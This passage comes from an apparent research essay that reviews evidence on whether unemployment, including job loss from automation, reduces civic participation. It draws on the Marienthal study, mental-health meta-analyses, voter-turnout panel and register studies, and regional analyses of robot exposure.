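The men had more free time than ever and did little with it. Of 100 men, 35 spent the morning and 41 spent the afternoon sitting at home, strolling or standing about. Another 14 spent the morning and 16 spent the afternoon at the Workmen's Club, mostly playing cards or chatting. One man described the end of his morning with the words "In the meantime midday comes around." Watching unseen from a window, the researchers counted how often people stopped while walking along the main street. Of the 68 men, 39 stopped three times or more,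 compared with 3 of the 32 women.

The women were still busy, since they had to run households on about a quarter of the former income. But many wanted to return to the factory, and said it was not only for the money. One 29-year-old said that, alone between her own four walls, "one isn't really alive". Remarks like this support Jahoda's later argument that a job provides company and a wider life, and show that a full day's activity at home did not replace these.

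The timing of people's reactions only partly fits Wortman and Brehm's theory of effort followed by helplessness. One man applied for 130 jobs in his first year without work and received no replies. By the time the researchers met him, he had stopped applying and spent half the day in bed. But some clubs became more active over time. The wrestling and football clubs closed and then restarted a year later, and the Theatre Club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930. Its president said that people had at first thought they would starve and had since got used to the situation. The book describes no collective protest, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because the team arrived more than two years after the closure.

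### What happened to the village afterwards

Political activity soon resumed in Marienthal, though not the kind Bauer would have wanted. *The Social Democracy*, by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, reports that the most important German nationalist club in the adjoining village merged into the local Nazi party in 1932. By 1934, Austria's new authoritarian regime had dissolved the local Social Democratic youth and paramilitary organizations. The factory reopened that year under a new owner. *Marienthal During National Socialism*, from the same archives, reports that most workers joined Nazi organizations after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. Others, mainly communists, resisted, and a cemetery memorial commemorates five who were executed in Vienna in 1944.

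This suggests that a resigned population may not stay inactive for good, but it does not show that unemployment turned the villagers into Nazis. Some of them had work again by 1938, and joining an organization under a dictatorship is not a free choice. In *Resiliency or Resignation*, Clavey (2019) argues that the study supported the view that the unemployed were as likely to become reactionaries as revolutionaries.

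Lazarsfeld wrote in a 1971 foreword that Hitler's early success probably came partly from taking large numbers of unemployed men into barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. People who have stopped reading the news and going to meetings might be easy recruits for whoever offers them something to do. If so, a period of withdrawal could leave a society less able to judge a movement when people become active again.

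Jahoda went back to Marienthal late in 1933. She opposed the new regime but supported its work scheme for the unemployed, because she thought only work could counter their resignation. Much later, the village became the site of a job guarantee trial.

### Why one village proves only so much

The villagers were very poor as well as unemployed. Average income was about one schilling a day, and 69 per cent of the families who recorded their meals had meat once a week at most, usually horse meat. Smaller emergency relief later replaced unemployment pay, and that relief could eventually stop. A permanent basic income would remove much of this financial pressure.

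In the table of incomes, the apathetic families had little more than half as much as the unbroken ones, which suggests how much money mattered. But poverty may not explain all of the difference between the groups. In one household the researchers used to illustrate apathy, the husband had no right to benefits because he had never worked regularly, so some of the family's problems predated the closure.

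The study also lacked a comparison group for most of its findings. The researchers did compare schoolchildren's Christmas wishes, and found that the presents Marienthal children wanted cost a third as much as those wanted by children in nearby villages. But they had no similar figures for adults' reading or club membership elsewhere, and the Depression may have reduced both even in places where the factory stayed open. Emigration also distorted the findings, because the 60 people who had left since 1930, 47 of them under forty, were probably among the most energetic.

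Jahoda and colleagues acknowledged some of these problems. They wrote that they had arranged the detailed data to fit their overall impressions, though they discarded impressions without objective support. In the 1971 foreword, Lazarsfeld conceded that their sampling had probably never been very good and that they had developed their categories by intuition. His 1932 report had already called for studies of places where unemployed people lived alongside people with jobs. Most later research has studied such places.

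### Mental health and life satisfaction

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (2009), by Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, is the largest summary of this research. It combines 237 studies that compared different people and 87 that followed the same people over time. On average, 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of the employed. The gap in distress was about half a standard deviation. It was larger for men than for women, for manual workers than for office workers, and in countries with weak unemployment protection.

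The effect is smaller in studies that followed people over time. Distress rose by about 0.2 standard deviations when people lost their jobs and fell by about a third of a standard deviation when they found work again. So part of the gap of half a standard deviation between unemployed and employed people must reflect who becomes and stays unemployed. Job loss does cause distress, including among people affected by factory closures. But two-thirds of the unemployed did not have psychological problems, and some of those who did would have had them anyway.

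A meta-analysis of 104 studies by Frances McKee-Ryan and colleagues, *Psychological and Physical Well-Being During Unemployment* (2005), also found a gap of around half a standard deviation in life satisfaction between unemployed and employed people. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004). Satisfaction fell sharply when people became unemployed and then recovered, but on average it did not return to its old level even after they found a new job. This is good evidence of scarring in life satisfaction, but a somewhat less satisfied person may be just as active a citizen.

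In *Links in the Chain of Adversity Following Job Loss*, Price, Choi and Vinokur examined how much of the distress comes from lack of money. They surveyed 756 Americans who had been out of work for less than 13 weeks, then surveyed them again after six months and two years. At two years, 71 per cent of those who replied were working at least 20 hours a week. The surveys measured financial strain, depression, health, everyday functioning and personal control, which combined self-esteem with people's belief that they could influence what happened to them.

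Their results suggest that being without work led to financial strain, which led to depression and a weaker sense of control. Loss of control explained much of why strain and depression were followed by poor health and difficulty coping with everyday responsibilities. At six months, depression had a correlation of 0.44 with financial strain but only −0.25 with having found work. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. Price and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kessler, House and Turner, in which financial strain accounted for 90 per cent of the explainable differences in mental health between employed and unemployed people.

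If money is that important, an adequate basic income would prevent much of the demoralization, and Jahoda's latent benefits would matter less than she thought. The order of events also differs from that in learned helplessness theory, because here depression contributed to the loss of control. The study is a limited test of the withdrawal claim, though, because it included only people who were still looking for work at the start and its measure of control did not cover politics.

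Averages like these hide large differences between people. Stolove, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno, in *Emergence of depression following job loss prospectively predicts lower rates of reemployment*, looked at 500 Americans, mostly in their fifties and sixties, who lost their jobs between 1996 and 2006. Interviewers had asked them about eight symptoms of depression every two years, before and after the loss. A statistical model sorted them into four groups:

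- 72 per cent had few symptoms throughout. The researchers called this group resilient.
- 10 per cent became depressed after losing their job.
- 9 per cent had many symptoms both before and after.
- 9 per cent had many symptoms before losing their job and fewer afterwards.

Almost as many people improved as got worse, which fits Danaher's point that many jobs are miserable.

Four years after losing their jobs, 60.4 per cent of the resilient group had work, compared with 33.3 per cent of the newly depressed, though there had been no clear difference after two years. Stolove and colleagues conclude that depression kept people out of work, rather than the other way round. That is plausible but not certain, because the model used symptoms from the fourth year to assign people to groups, so some may have become depressed because they still had no job. The newly depressed group was also small,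 at about 50 people.

In this study, "resilient" means having few symptoms of depression. A resigned family in Marienthal, with a tidy home, no hopes and a fairly calm mood, might well have qualified. The 72 per cent figure is therefore strong evidence against mass depression but only moderate evidence against withdrawal. The sample was also largely made up of people near retirement, an age when being without a job was not unusual, and they lost their jobs while other employers were still hiring.

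### Whether unemployment changes personality

The withdrawal claim would be stronger if unemployment changed people's personalities in ways that outlasted the unemployment. *Personality Change Following Unemployment* (2015), by Christopher Boyce and colleagues, compared personality questionnaires that 6,769 German adults completed in 2005 and 2009. It found that people who had been out of work for one to four years had changed in agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness compared with people who kept their jobs, while those who had found new work had changed little. Less conscientious and less open people might take less interest in public affairs.

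The evidence was weaker than the sample size suggests, because only about 210 people had stayed unemployed and the analysis divided them by sex and years out of work. Each group had about 26 people on average, few enough for chance to produce convincing patterns. In *No Personality Change Following Unemployment* (2019), Timo Gnambs and Barbara Stiglbauer repeated the test with an analysis plan they had registered in advance and found no change. Until somebody finds the original effect again in a larger sample, it shouldn't count as support for the claim.

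### Social life and trust

Studies of social participation are more directly relevant to civic life. In *Bowling Alone or Bowling at All?* (2017), Lars Kunze and Nicolai Suppa used a long-running German survey to compare people's social activities before and after they became unemployed. Participation fell, and for some activities the fall was lasting. The result also held for people who lost their jobs because their workplace closed.

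Laura Pohlan's *Unemployment and Social Exclusion* (2019) combined German survey answers with administrative records to compare people who lost their jobs with similar people who did not. The unemployed felt less integrated into society, and their life satisfaction, mental health and belief in their own abilities declined. These effects grew the longer people were unemployed and persisted after they found new jobs, but were weaker for people with a partner or a good education. Feeling excluded is close to the sense of no longer counting described in the withdrawal claim, but people can still go to meetings when they feel excluded.

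Of the studies that measured actual membership in groups, Jennie Brand and Sarah Burgard's *Job Displacement and Social Participation over the Lifecourse* (2008) covered the longest period, with more than 45 years of data on people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Workers who lost a job in their prime earning years were less likely to take part in social and community groups long afterwards, but those who lost one shortly before retirement were not. The link appeared after a single job loss and was no stronger after several. If each new failure taught people that effort was useless, repeated job losses should reduce participation more than a single loss does.

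Brand and Burgard then tested whether the displaced took part less because they had become poorer or more depressed, and found that those changes explained very little of the decline. In *(Dis)placing Trust* (2015), a study of British people born in 1958, James Laurence found that those who had lost a job involuntarily between the ages of 33 and 50 were less inclined to trust other people, and that the difference was still there at least nine years later. Similarly, physical health, mental well-being and people's sense of control over their lives did not explain the loss of trust. It was greatest among people who had been most attached to work.

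These two findings are the most awkward in this literature for the withdrawal claim. They confirm that one job loss can reduce people's involvement and trust for many years, but they give little support to the idea that demoralization is the reason. Other explanations fit at least as well. Displaced workers lose the colleagues who used to invite them to activities, as the resource theory of Verba, Schlozman and Brady suggests. They may also have learned that an employer can break what they took to be a promise, and so trust other people less.

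However, the surveys were many years apart. A worker might have been depressed for a year, dropped out of every group, and recovered before the next interview without ever rejoining. That interview would show the lost memberships but not the depression. More frequent surveys would be needed to rule this out.

### What people do with the extra time

In *Time Use During the Great Recession* (2013), Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis studied what Americans did with the hours they no longer worked. They used detailed diaries from 2003 to 2010 to compare states where working hours fell a lot with states where they fell less. About half of the lost working time went to leisure, mostly sleep and television. Another 30 per cent went to housework and similar unpaid tasks, and between 2 and 6 per cent went to looking for a job. People also spent more time on education, childcare and their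 health.

For someone who had worked 40 hours a week, these proportions would mean about 20 more hours of leisure, 12 more hours of housework and one or two hours of job hunting. But the estimates are averages across states and include people who kept their jobs on shorter hours, so a particular unemployed person might spend the time quite differently.

The pattern resembles the one in Marienthal, but without the hunger. It suggests that lack of time had not kept most people out of civic life, since they had plenty of free time and mostly used it for other things. This weakens the hope that automation will lead people across the country to spend their free time on civic life and volunteering. But people with secure incomes also like to sleep and watch television, so the pattern is not evidence of despair.

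### Lost work or lost standing

Unemployed people lose a job and also fail to do what others expect of adults their age. The two usually happen together, but retirement separates them, because an unemployed person who reaches retirement still has no job but is no longer expected to have one.

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used this comparison in *Changing Identity* (2014), again with German survey data. Life satisfaction hardly changed when people retired from a job, but it rose considerably for those who retired after a period of unemployment, even though their daily lives changed little. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb concluded that a large part of the harm of unemployment had come from failing to live up to a social norm. Retirement also ends the pressure to apply for jobs and the uncertainty about benefits, which may account for some of the improvement.

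If unemployment hurts because it lowers people's social standing, it should hurt less where it is common. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain felt better when more people in their region were out of work, or when their partner or others in the household were. The effect was much stronger for men. Jahoda and colleagues had similarly suggested in 1933 that despair might begin at a higher income in places where only some people had lost their jobs.

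Both results make it less likely that mass unemployment caused by AI would produce distress in proportion to the number of jobs lost. They are weaker evidence against passivity. Clark also found that people whose well-being fell most when they became unemployed were less likely to remain unemployed, perhaps because unhappiness motivated them to look for a way out. That motivation is weaker where joblessness is normal and bearable. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale similarly predicted that universal helplessness would involve less shame but no more activity, which is roughly how the resigned majority in Marienthal lived.

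Neither study observed a society in which most adults had no prospect of work. Unemployment varied across Clark's regions, but most people there still had jobs and were expected to work. The German retirees had reached a stage of life that their neighbours respected and that they themselves had often looked forward to. A 25-year-old who has never been needed at work might not get the same respect, even if nobody blamed him for being out of work.

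## Panel and register studies of voting after job loss

Researchers can measure voting better than any other form of civic participation, because some countries record who voted and let researchers link those records to employment data. Voting also takes less effort than most other forms. Someone who has stopped going to meetings may still vote every few years, so a small fall in turnout can accompany a larger withdrawal from other activities.

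### Withdrawal against mobilization

In 1982 the political scientist Steven Rosenstone set out two positions that researchers still debate. The withdrawal position is that people who lose their jobs are too busy coping with their own problems to think about politics, that they lose touch with colleagues, and that other people may look down on them. The mobilization position goes back to the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who argued in 1960 that people vote to get help with problems they cannot solve alone. On this view, unemployed people vote to demand jobs or punish the government.

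Rosenstone's data came from the 1974 American election. People who had recently lost their jobs voted less than similar people in work, but those unemployed for more than sixteen weeks voted about as often as people in work. He thought claiming benefits and other urgent tasks crowded out politics at first, and that people then returned to their old habits. This is the reverse of the order in Wortman and Brehm's theory, in which people fight first and give up later.

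### Comparing people with different work histories

Azzollini (2021), in *The Scar Effects of Unemployment on Electoral Participation*, compared 78,718 citizens of 26 countries in and around Europe. Between 2008 and 2016, interviewers asked them, within a year of a national election, whether they had voted and whether they had ever been unemployed for more than three months or more than a year. The analysis controlled for age, education, social class, income and current employment.

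Predicted turnout was 76.1 per cent among people who had been unemployed for more than a year and 85.1 per cent among those with no long spell of unemployment. The headline result reports this difference as 9 per cent, but it is 9 percentage points, which means the long-term unemployed were about 11 per cent less likely to vote.

However, Azzollini also reports a much smaller effect in the same article, where a year of unemployment multiplies the odds of voting by 0.871. The odds are the chance of voting divided by the chance of not voting, so turnout of 85.1 per cent means odds of about 5.7 to 1. Multiplying by 0.871 gives odds of about 5 to 1, or turnout of about 83 per cent, which is a drop of about 2 points. The article presents both figures as coming from the same statistical model and does not explain why they disagree. The smaller effect is closer to what researchers find when they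 follow the same people over time.

Azzollini's other main result is that past unemployment reduces turnout less where local unemployment is high. In regions where about 3 per cent of the workforce was unemployed, the long-term group's turnout was 13.5 points lower than that of people with no long spell. Where the rate was 20 per cent, the gap was 4.7 points. Again, the odds imply smaller gaps, of about 5 points in the low-unemployment regions and none once unemployment reaches about 15 per cent.

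Azzollini favours stigma as the explanation. If nearly everyone else has work, people blame themselves for being unemployed and withdraw, whereas people in a region with few jobs are more likely to blame the government. This would fit Clark's finding that unemployment hurts less where more people share it. Azzollini goes further in the University of Oxford press release *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says Oxford study*, which quotes him as saying that the stigma people feel affects turnout more than hardship does. But the analysis included no measure of stigma or self-blame. Alternatively, people who stay unemployed for a year when jobs are plentiful may have more illness or other problems that also keep them from voting. Azzollini checked for such differences and still favoured stigma, but could not observe whether people had voted before they lost their jobs.

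The stigma result suggests that each displaced person would withdraw less if unemployment were widespread, but this may not hold for whole countries. Azzollini cites a 2016 study by Marx and Nguyen, which found that being unemployed reduced political participation more in European countries with high unemployment. A region with few jobs can still get help from a rich national government. If jobs disappear across a whole country, its government may have less to offer, and people may see less point in asking for help.

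Neither result shows why unemployed people vote less. Adman looked for the reason in *Unemployment, workplace democracy and political participation*, using a 1997 survey of 1,460 people in Sweden. Unemployed people were less likely to vote, contact officials or sign petitions than employed people of similar social background, and they felt less able to influence politics. Only activity in political parties was unaffected. Adman then used Verba, Schlozman and Brady's resource theory, in which people stay out of politics because they can't take part, don't want to, or weren't asked.

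Lower income, less activity in associations and fewer invitations to take part explained most of the difference in voting and in contacting officials. Political interest and political efficacy explained little. Unemployed people were also more dissatisfied with their working lives, and dissatisfied people were more active, but Adman found that this mobilizing effect was much weaker than the effect of lost resources.

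If Adman is right, unemployed people vote less mainly because they are poorer and more isolated, and demoralization matters much less than the withdrawal claim requires. Replacing their income would then remove part of the problem, and trials of cash payments can test this. But the survey interviewed people only once, and some may have left their associations because of despair. In that case, Adman's method would attribute the effect of that despair to lost memberships. A sample of this size also contains few unemployed people.

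### Following the same people over time

Azzollini (2023, *Doubly disadvantaged*) used two British surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly between 1991 and 2020. He matched people who became unemployed with similar people who did not, and separately compared each person's voting before and after unemployment. A third analysis made the same before-and-after comparison but allowed for people already being on different paths before unemployment. On average, unemployment reduced turnout by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation.

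If 75 per cent of people vote, the standard deviation of turnout is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 43 percentage points, so an effect of 5 per cent of a standard deviation is about 2 points. At age 20 the effect was 21 per cent of a standard deviation, or about 9 points on the same assumption. After 35 it was weak or indistinguishable from zero. The first spell of unemployment had the largest effect, which lasted up to five years among people under 35.

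One explanation for the age pattern is that people form political habits when young and keep them. Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff (2017) argued in *Off to a Bad Start* that the skills and contacts people gain at work affect their political involvement mainly in adolescence and early adulthood. Studies that combine all ages would therefore underestimate the effect of unemployment on young workers and overestimate it for older ones. Their study used German panel data and focused on political interest, but according to Azzollini it also found that people who had been unemployed before 30 still voted less at 40.

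*Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation* (Österman and Brännlund, 2023) used official Swedish voting records to compare the same people's turnout across nine elections between 1970 and 2018. It found that unemployment reduced turnout modestly, as did losing a relatively well-paid job. Young people accounted for these effects. Turnout fell less among people whose former colleagues had mostly voted, perhaps because they had picked up the habit at work, though the evidence for this difference is statistically weak.

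The best evidence for mobilization comes from Norway. Grøtting (2024), in *From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes*, a master's thesis in economics, linked the official voting records of 977,404 people aged 25 to 62 with monthly unemployment records. It covered local elections in 2015 and 2019 and the general election of 2017, in 27 of Norway's largest municipalities. The estimated effect changed sign as the comparison improved:

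| Who is compared | Turnout when unemployed in the election month |
|---|---|
| All unemployed people with all others | 14.3 points lower |
| People with similar backgrounds in the same municipality | 3.1 points lower |
| The same person at different elections | 2.5 points higher |
| The same person, also allowing for unemployment in the previous two years | 2.1 points higher |

The first row shows the gap a simple survey would find, most of which comes from who becomes unemployed. Adjusting for age, income, education and similar characteristics still left a gap of 3 points, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for withdrawal. But people who lost their jobs only after an election had already voted much less than others in it, and unemployment cannot have caused that difference. When Grøtting compared the same people at different times, they were slightly more likely to vote when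 they were out of work.

The increase was also brief. Unemployment that had ended within the year before the election raised turnout by 0.7 points, and after two years there was no effect. Grøtting suggests that unemployed people had more time to follow the campaign or more reason to care about the result. About half of the non-voters in a Norwegian survey after the 2019 election said they had not had time to vote. Both explanations fit an effect that disappears soon after unemployment ends, but the voting records do not show people's reasons.

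### Why Norway and Sweden disagree

The opposite results from Sweden and Norway are surprising, because the two neighbouring countries have similar institutions and similar records. Part of the difference may come from the timing of the data. The Swedish records showed whether people had been unemployed during the year and whether they had any earnings in November, two months after the election. Grøtting applied the Swedish definition of unemployment to the Norwegian data and found that it missed 22 per cent of those who were unemployed in the election month. Of the people it counted as unemployed, 36 per cent had been in work.

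With the Swedish definition, the estimated increase in Norway fell from 2.5 points to 0.9 but did not become a decrease. Poor timing could therefore have hidden some mobilization in Sweden, but it would not explain the whole disagreement. Norway's unemployment benefits replace a relatively large share of earnings, while Sweden's union-run insurance has become less generous, which may have made unemployment more disruptive in Sweden. The Swedish study also covers almost fifty years, including the deep recession of the 1990s, whereas the Norwegian one covers three elections in four years. In 2015, an oil slump had just put many fairly well-off Norwegian workers out of a job, and they may have been more likely than most to respond by voting.

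The Norwegian result comes from a master's thesis on three elections and should not outweigh the Swedish and British research, whose estimates Grøtting puts at a fall of roughly 1.5 to 3 percentage points. But the Norwegian sample is very large, its employment data are more precise, and the result held in several checks, including one that extended the sample to 20-year-olds. Together, the studies suggest that unemployment has a small average effect on adults' turnout, which may be negative or positive depending on the country.

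Effects of that size do not support the idea that displaced workers stop voting in large numbers. The evidence for young people is more worrying. In Britain and Sweden, established voters mostly kept voting after losing a job, but people who had not yet formed the habit were less likely to vote. If AI reduces entry-level hiring before it displaces experienced staff, as some people expect, turnout could fall most among people who have never had a job. None of these studies followed such a generation, and they cannot show whether people who don't vote when young would start later in life.

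In Brazil, administrative records covering all formal workers show that people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became more likely to join a political party and to run for local office. Only a small minority of displaced workers run, too few to affect turnout figures much, but a few newcomers could make a noticeable difference to a town council.

### What surveys get wrong about turnout

The British and European studies rely on people saying whether they voted, and surveys overstate turnout because some non-voters claim to have voted. This can distort comparisons between employed and unemployed people, especially if non-voters in one group are more likely to make this claim. Suppose 70 per cent of employed people and 65 per cent of unemployed people voted. If a third of employed non-voters and a fifth of unemployed non-voters say that they voted, the survey will show turnout of 80 and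 72 per cent, a gap of 8 points instead of 5. If a third of the non-voters in both groups say so, the survey will show a gap of about 3 points.

Azzollini ran three checks for over-reporting and found that the European results held. Official records avoid this problem. They also include people who would refuse to answer a survey, which is one reason Österman and Lindgren used Swedish registers in *Unemployment*. People who have withdrawn from public life may be especially likely to refuse, so surveys could miss some of the withdrawal.

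Registers provide the most reliable evidence on turnout, but they do not record mood or motives, so researchers cannot use them to test whether demoralization caused any change in turnout after job loss.

### Elections when many people are out of work

In *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer*, Burden and Wichowsky (2014) found that voter turnout in US counties was higher when unemployment was higher. They ruled out closer elections as the explanation, and argue that a worsening economy worries citizens and prompts them to look for remedies.

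Turnout in a county can rise even if its unemployed residents vote less. Suppose unemployment rises from 5 to 10 per cent, and each newly unemployed person becomes 7 points less likely to vote. That lowers total turnout by 0.35 points (0.05 × 7). The 90 per cent who still have jobs make up the whole loss if worry about their own jobs or their neighbours makes them 0.4 points more likely to vote. If half of all workers had lost their jobs, the other half would have to become about 7 points more likely to vote to offset the loss. Employed people can offset the withdrawal of the unemployed in an ordinary recession, but this gets harder as the share without work grows.

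Aytaç, Rau and Stokes (2018), in *Beyond Opportunity Costs*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They analysed an American government survey for twenty national elections between 1974 and 2014, with about 112,000 interviews per election. In nearly every election, unemployed people were less likely to report voting, even after adjustment for age, income, race and other differences. The gap was 7.6 points in 1982, when unemployment was highest, and 7.0 points in 2000, when it was lowest.

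The elections differed in how turnout changed as people's unemployment went on. In 1982, people who had been out of work for about three months were 3.8 points more likely to vote than those who had just lost their jobs, enough to make up about half of the initial fall. In 2000 the difference was only 1.1 points and could have been due to chance. With three exceptions, this recovery appeared in elections when the unemployment rate was above 5.7 per cent and was absent when it was lower. The election Rosenstone studied was one of those with higher unemployment and a recovery in turnout.

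Rosenstone's explanation was that people get through their urgent tasks, but that should happen whether unemployment is high or low. Aytaç and colleagues instead point to emotions and campaigns. People who lose their jobs tend to feel guilty and blame themselves, which makes them withdraw. When unemployment is high, opposition candidates have a reason to talk about it and blame the government. Bill Clinton said "jobs" thirteen times in his 1992 speech accepting the Democratic presidential nomination. Four years later, when unemployment was much lower, his Republican challenger Bob Dole said it twice. Unemployed people who hear the government blamed may become angry instead of ashamed, and angry people are more likely to act.

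In October 2016, 750 unemployed Americans took part in an online experiment on whether blaming politicians for unemployment makes people more willing to vote. One group read nothing, a second read a news story about an unemployed woman struggling to find work, and a third read the same story followed by a passage blaming politicians and the government for unemployment. The story alone made people feel less guilty but no more willing to vote. The passage about politicians made them angrier and raised their stated intention to vote by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and by about half a point among people who had not voted in 2012. The same passage had no effect in an earlier trial with 810 people who had jobs.

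The story on its own led to less shame but no more activity, as Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale's idea of universal helplessness predicts. This is also evidence against the hope that unemployed people will return to politics simply because so many others are in the same position. They may need someone to tell them that the government is responsible and that voting can change something. Opposition parties would normally have a strong reason to say so. But if all the main parties treated automation as unavoidable, or depended on the companies behind it, unemployed people might not hear this message even if unemployment were very high.

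The experiment measured intentions to vote a few weeks before an unusually heated election, and many people who say they will vote do not. The survey data compare different people, and the Norwegian results show how misleading such comparisons can be. People who had been unemployed for three months in a recession may always have voted more regularly than those unemployed for as long in a boom. Aytaç and colleagues found no important differences in age, income or similar characteristics between the unemployed in good and bad years, but unemployed Norwegians differed from others in ways that such characteristics did not capture.

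### Workers who still have threatened jobs

Automation also affects the politics of people who have not lost their jobs. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) studied semi-skilled workers in routine jobs, whose occupations are shrinking as technology advances. Using panel data from three rich democracies and a separate survey, Kurer found that people who felt they were losing social status were more likely to support conservative and especially right-wing populist parties, while being poor did not have this effect.

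This suggests that workers who keep a threatened job react differently from those who lose it. A clerk whose colleagues software is gradually replacing still has a wage and a position to defend, and so fits Kurer's description of a voter drawn to the populist right. Someone who has already lost the job is closer to hardship than to relative decline. Kurer's results concern which parties people support, so they do not show that people who lose their jobs don't vote.

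Workers who fear automation also complicate studies that compare the unemployed with people in work. If that fear makes employed people vote more, turnout among the unemployed will look low by comparison even if it has not changed, and a researcher could wrongly report withdrawal.

If Kurer is right, much of the early protest against AI may come from people who are still employed. As more of them lose their jobs, fewer will be left to react this way, and the protest vote could shrink even as job losses grow. Kurer also suggests that traditional welfare policy might do little to reduce support for right-wing populists, because their voters are reacting to a loss of standing. A basic income could therefore protect displaced workers from poverty without satisfying the workers who fear they will be next.

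## Regions and occupations exposed to robots, trade and plant closures

A declining factory may discourage its remaining workers, local shopkeepers and teenagers who had expected to work there, as well as the people it lays off. Studies of individuals would miss part of this effect, but comparisons of whole regions can detect it. Regional comparisons also let researchers separate job losses by cause. The unemployed people in the panel studies had lost their jobs for many reasons, while the withdrawal claim is about jobs lost to machines.

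Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, compared how industrial robots and Chinese imports affected turnout between 2000 and 2016. Both reduced local incomes, but only robots clearly reduced turnout.

### How to measure a region's exposure to robots

Chugunova and colleagues estimated each area's exposure to robots from its industries, using a method that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. The areas were 722 local labour markets, groups of counties where people live and commute to work. For each of 19 industries, they took the national increase in robots per thousand workers and subtracted the part that the industry's growth in output would explain. They then multiplied the result by the share of local workers who were in that industry in 1990, and added up the results for all the industries.

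In an invented example, car makers nationwide added 10 robots per thousand workers, food processors added 1 and other industries added none. A town with 15 per cent of its workers in car making and 10 per cent in food processing has an exposure of 0.15 × 10 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.6 robots per thousand workers. A town with the same share in food processing but only 1 per cent in car making has an exposure of 0.2. The employment shares date from 1990, so later local events, such as a plant closing in 2005, do not change them.

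Firms' decisions to buy robots may still depend on things that also affect voting. For example, if new laws weaken unions in some states, wages there may fall, which gives firms less reason to buy robots, and workers may become less active in politics because no union contacts them. Those states would then have both fewer robots and lower turnout, which could hide a harmful effect of robots on turnout.

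Economists deal with this problem by using an instrumental variable, which affects the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Chugunova and colleagues used the growth of robots in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, where firms adopted robots earlier than in the United States. If plastics firms in both Denmark and Ohio install robots, it is probably because robots have become better or cheaper, and robot use in Denmark has no other obvious connection with whether people in Ohio vote. The researchers predicted each area's exposure to robots from the European figures and the area's mix of industries in 1970, then related turnout only to this predicted exposure. For imports, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries in the same way.

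This does not rule out every other explanation. Car making uses far more robots per worker than most industries, in Europe as well as in America, so many of the most exposed places are car towns. Anything else that happened to car towns in those years, such as the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, could look like an effect of robots. Chugunova and colleagues adjusted for each area's region, population, earlier voting trend and share of workers in manufacturing, but those adjustments do not separate car towns from other factory towns.

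### What happened to turnout

The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, which for robots is about half a robot per thousand workers. The income figures are ten-year changes measured between 1990 and 2015, and the other figures cover 2000 to 2016.

| Outcome | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Household income per adult | $571 lower | $765 lower |
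| Manufacturing employment | No clear effect | 7.5% lower |
| Other employment | 1.7% lower | No clear effect |
| Growth in votes for president over eight years | 1.0 point lower | No clear effect |
| Presidential turnout | 0.5 points lower | No clear effect |

Chugunova and colleagues found that votes for president grew by 7.9 per cent on average over eight years, and that one standard deviation more exposure would reduce this growth to about 6.9 per cent. They summarize this as a 1-point fall in turnout, but since only a little over half of adult citizens voted, 1 per cent fewer votes lowers turnout by about half a point.

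Turnout rose by 4.7 points in the average county between 2000 and 2016, and by 4.5 points in the quarter of counties most exposed to robots. The estimate therefore means that turnout in most of these counties rose less than it otherwise would have, not that it fell.

The difference between robots and imports is also less certain than the effect of robots. Within the margin of error, imports could have lowered presidential turnout by about 0.5 points or raised it by as much as 0.8, so they may have reduced turnout slightly too. In House elections, robots again reduced the number of votes, and imports may have increased it.

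American industry added about 80,000 robots in each eight-year period. Chugunova and colleagues estimate that this led to about a million fewer votes per period, or 13 per robot. The estimate assumes that regional differences can be added up into a national total. Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated that each robot eliminated about six jobs.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the studies of individuals. If losing a job lowers someone's chance of voting by 2 points, as the British panel data suggest, six lost jobs would mean 0.12 fewer votes. The regional estimate is about a hundred times as large. Either robots discourage many more people from voting than they displace, or the comparison between regions reflects something besides robots.

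Chugunova and colleagues studied individuals using the General Social Survey, which asks Americans whether they voted. Those with one standard deviation more personal exposure to robots were 12 percentage points less likely to have voted in the last presidential election. The researchers based exposure on the occupation they predicted for each person from characteristics such as age, education, home region and father's occupation. They did not use people's actual jobs because automation may already have pushed some into other work. They then adjusted for the respondent's own age, schooling, sex and income, so much of the remaining difference in exposure reflects family background. People from working-class families may vote less for reasons unrelated to robots. The survey is also too imprecise to show whether living in an exposed area has a separate half-point effect.

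### Whether people think the government can help

Chugunova and colleagues' explanation is that voters see automation as inevitable. In the calculus of voting, this lowers the benefit a voter expects if their preferred side wins. To test the idea, they recruited 835 Americans online in early 2021 and gave each a short newspaper article about factory layoffs. The articles differed only in the reason given for the layoffs.

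| Answer | New machines | Foreign competition | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layoffs were inevitable | 49.5% | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| The federal government could have prevented them | 6% | 21% | 3% |
| The government should do nothing | 9% | 5% | 11% |

People who read about machines were more fatalistic, but the experiment did not detect more demoralization among them. Their emotional reactions and sense of control over their own lives were similar to those of the other groups. All three groups rated voting as very important, with an average of 6.3 out of 7. Greater fatalism could reduce turnout, but that is an inference from the experiment's results.

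If the explanation is right, a basic income would do little to get these people to vote again, but a credible policy on automation might.

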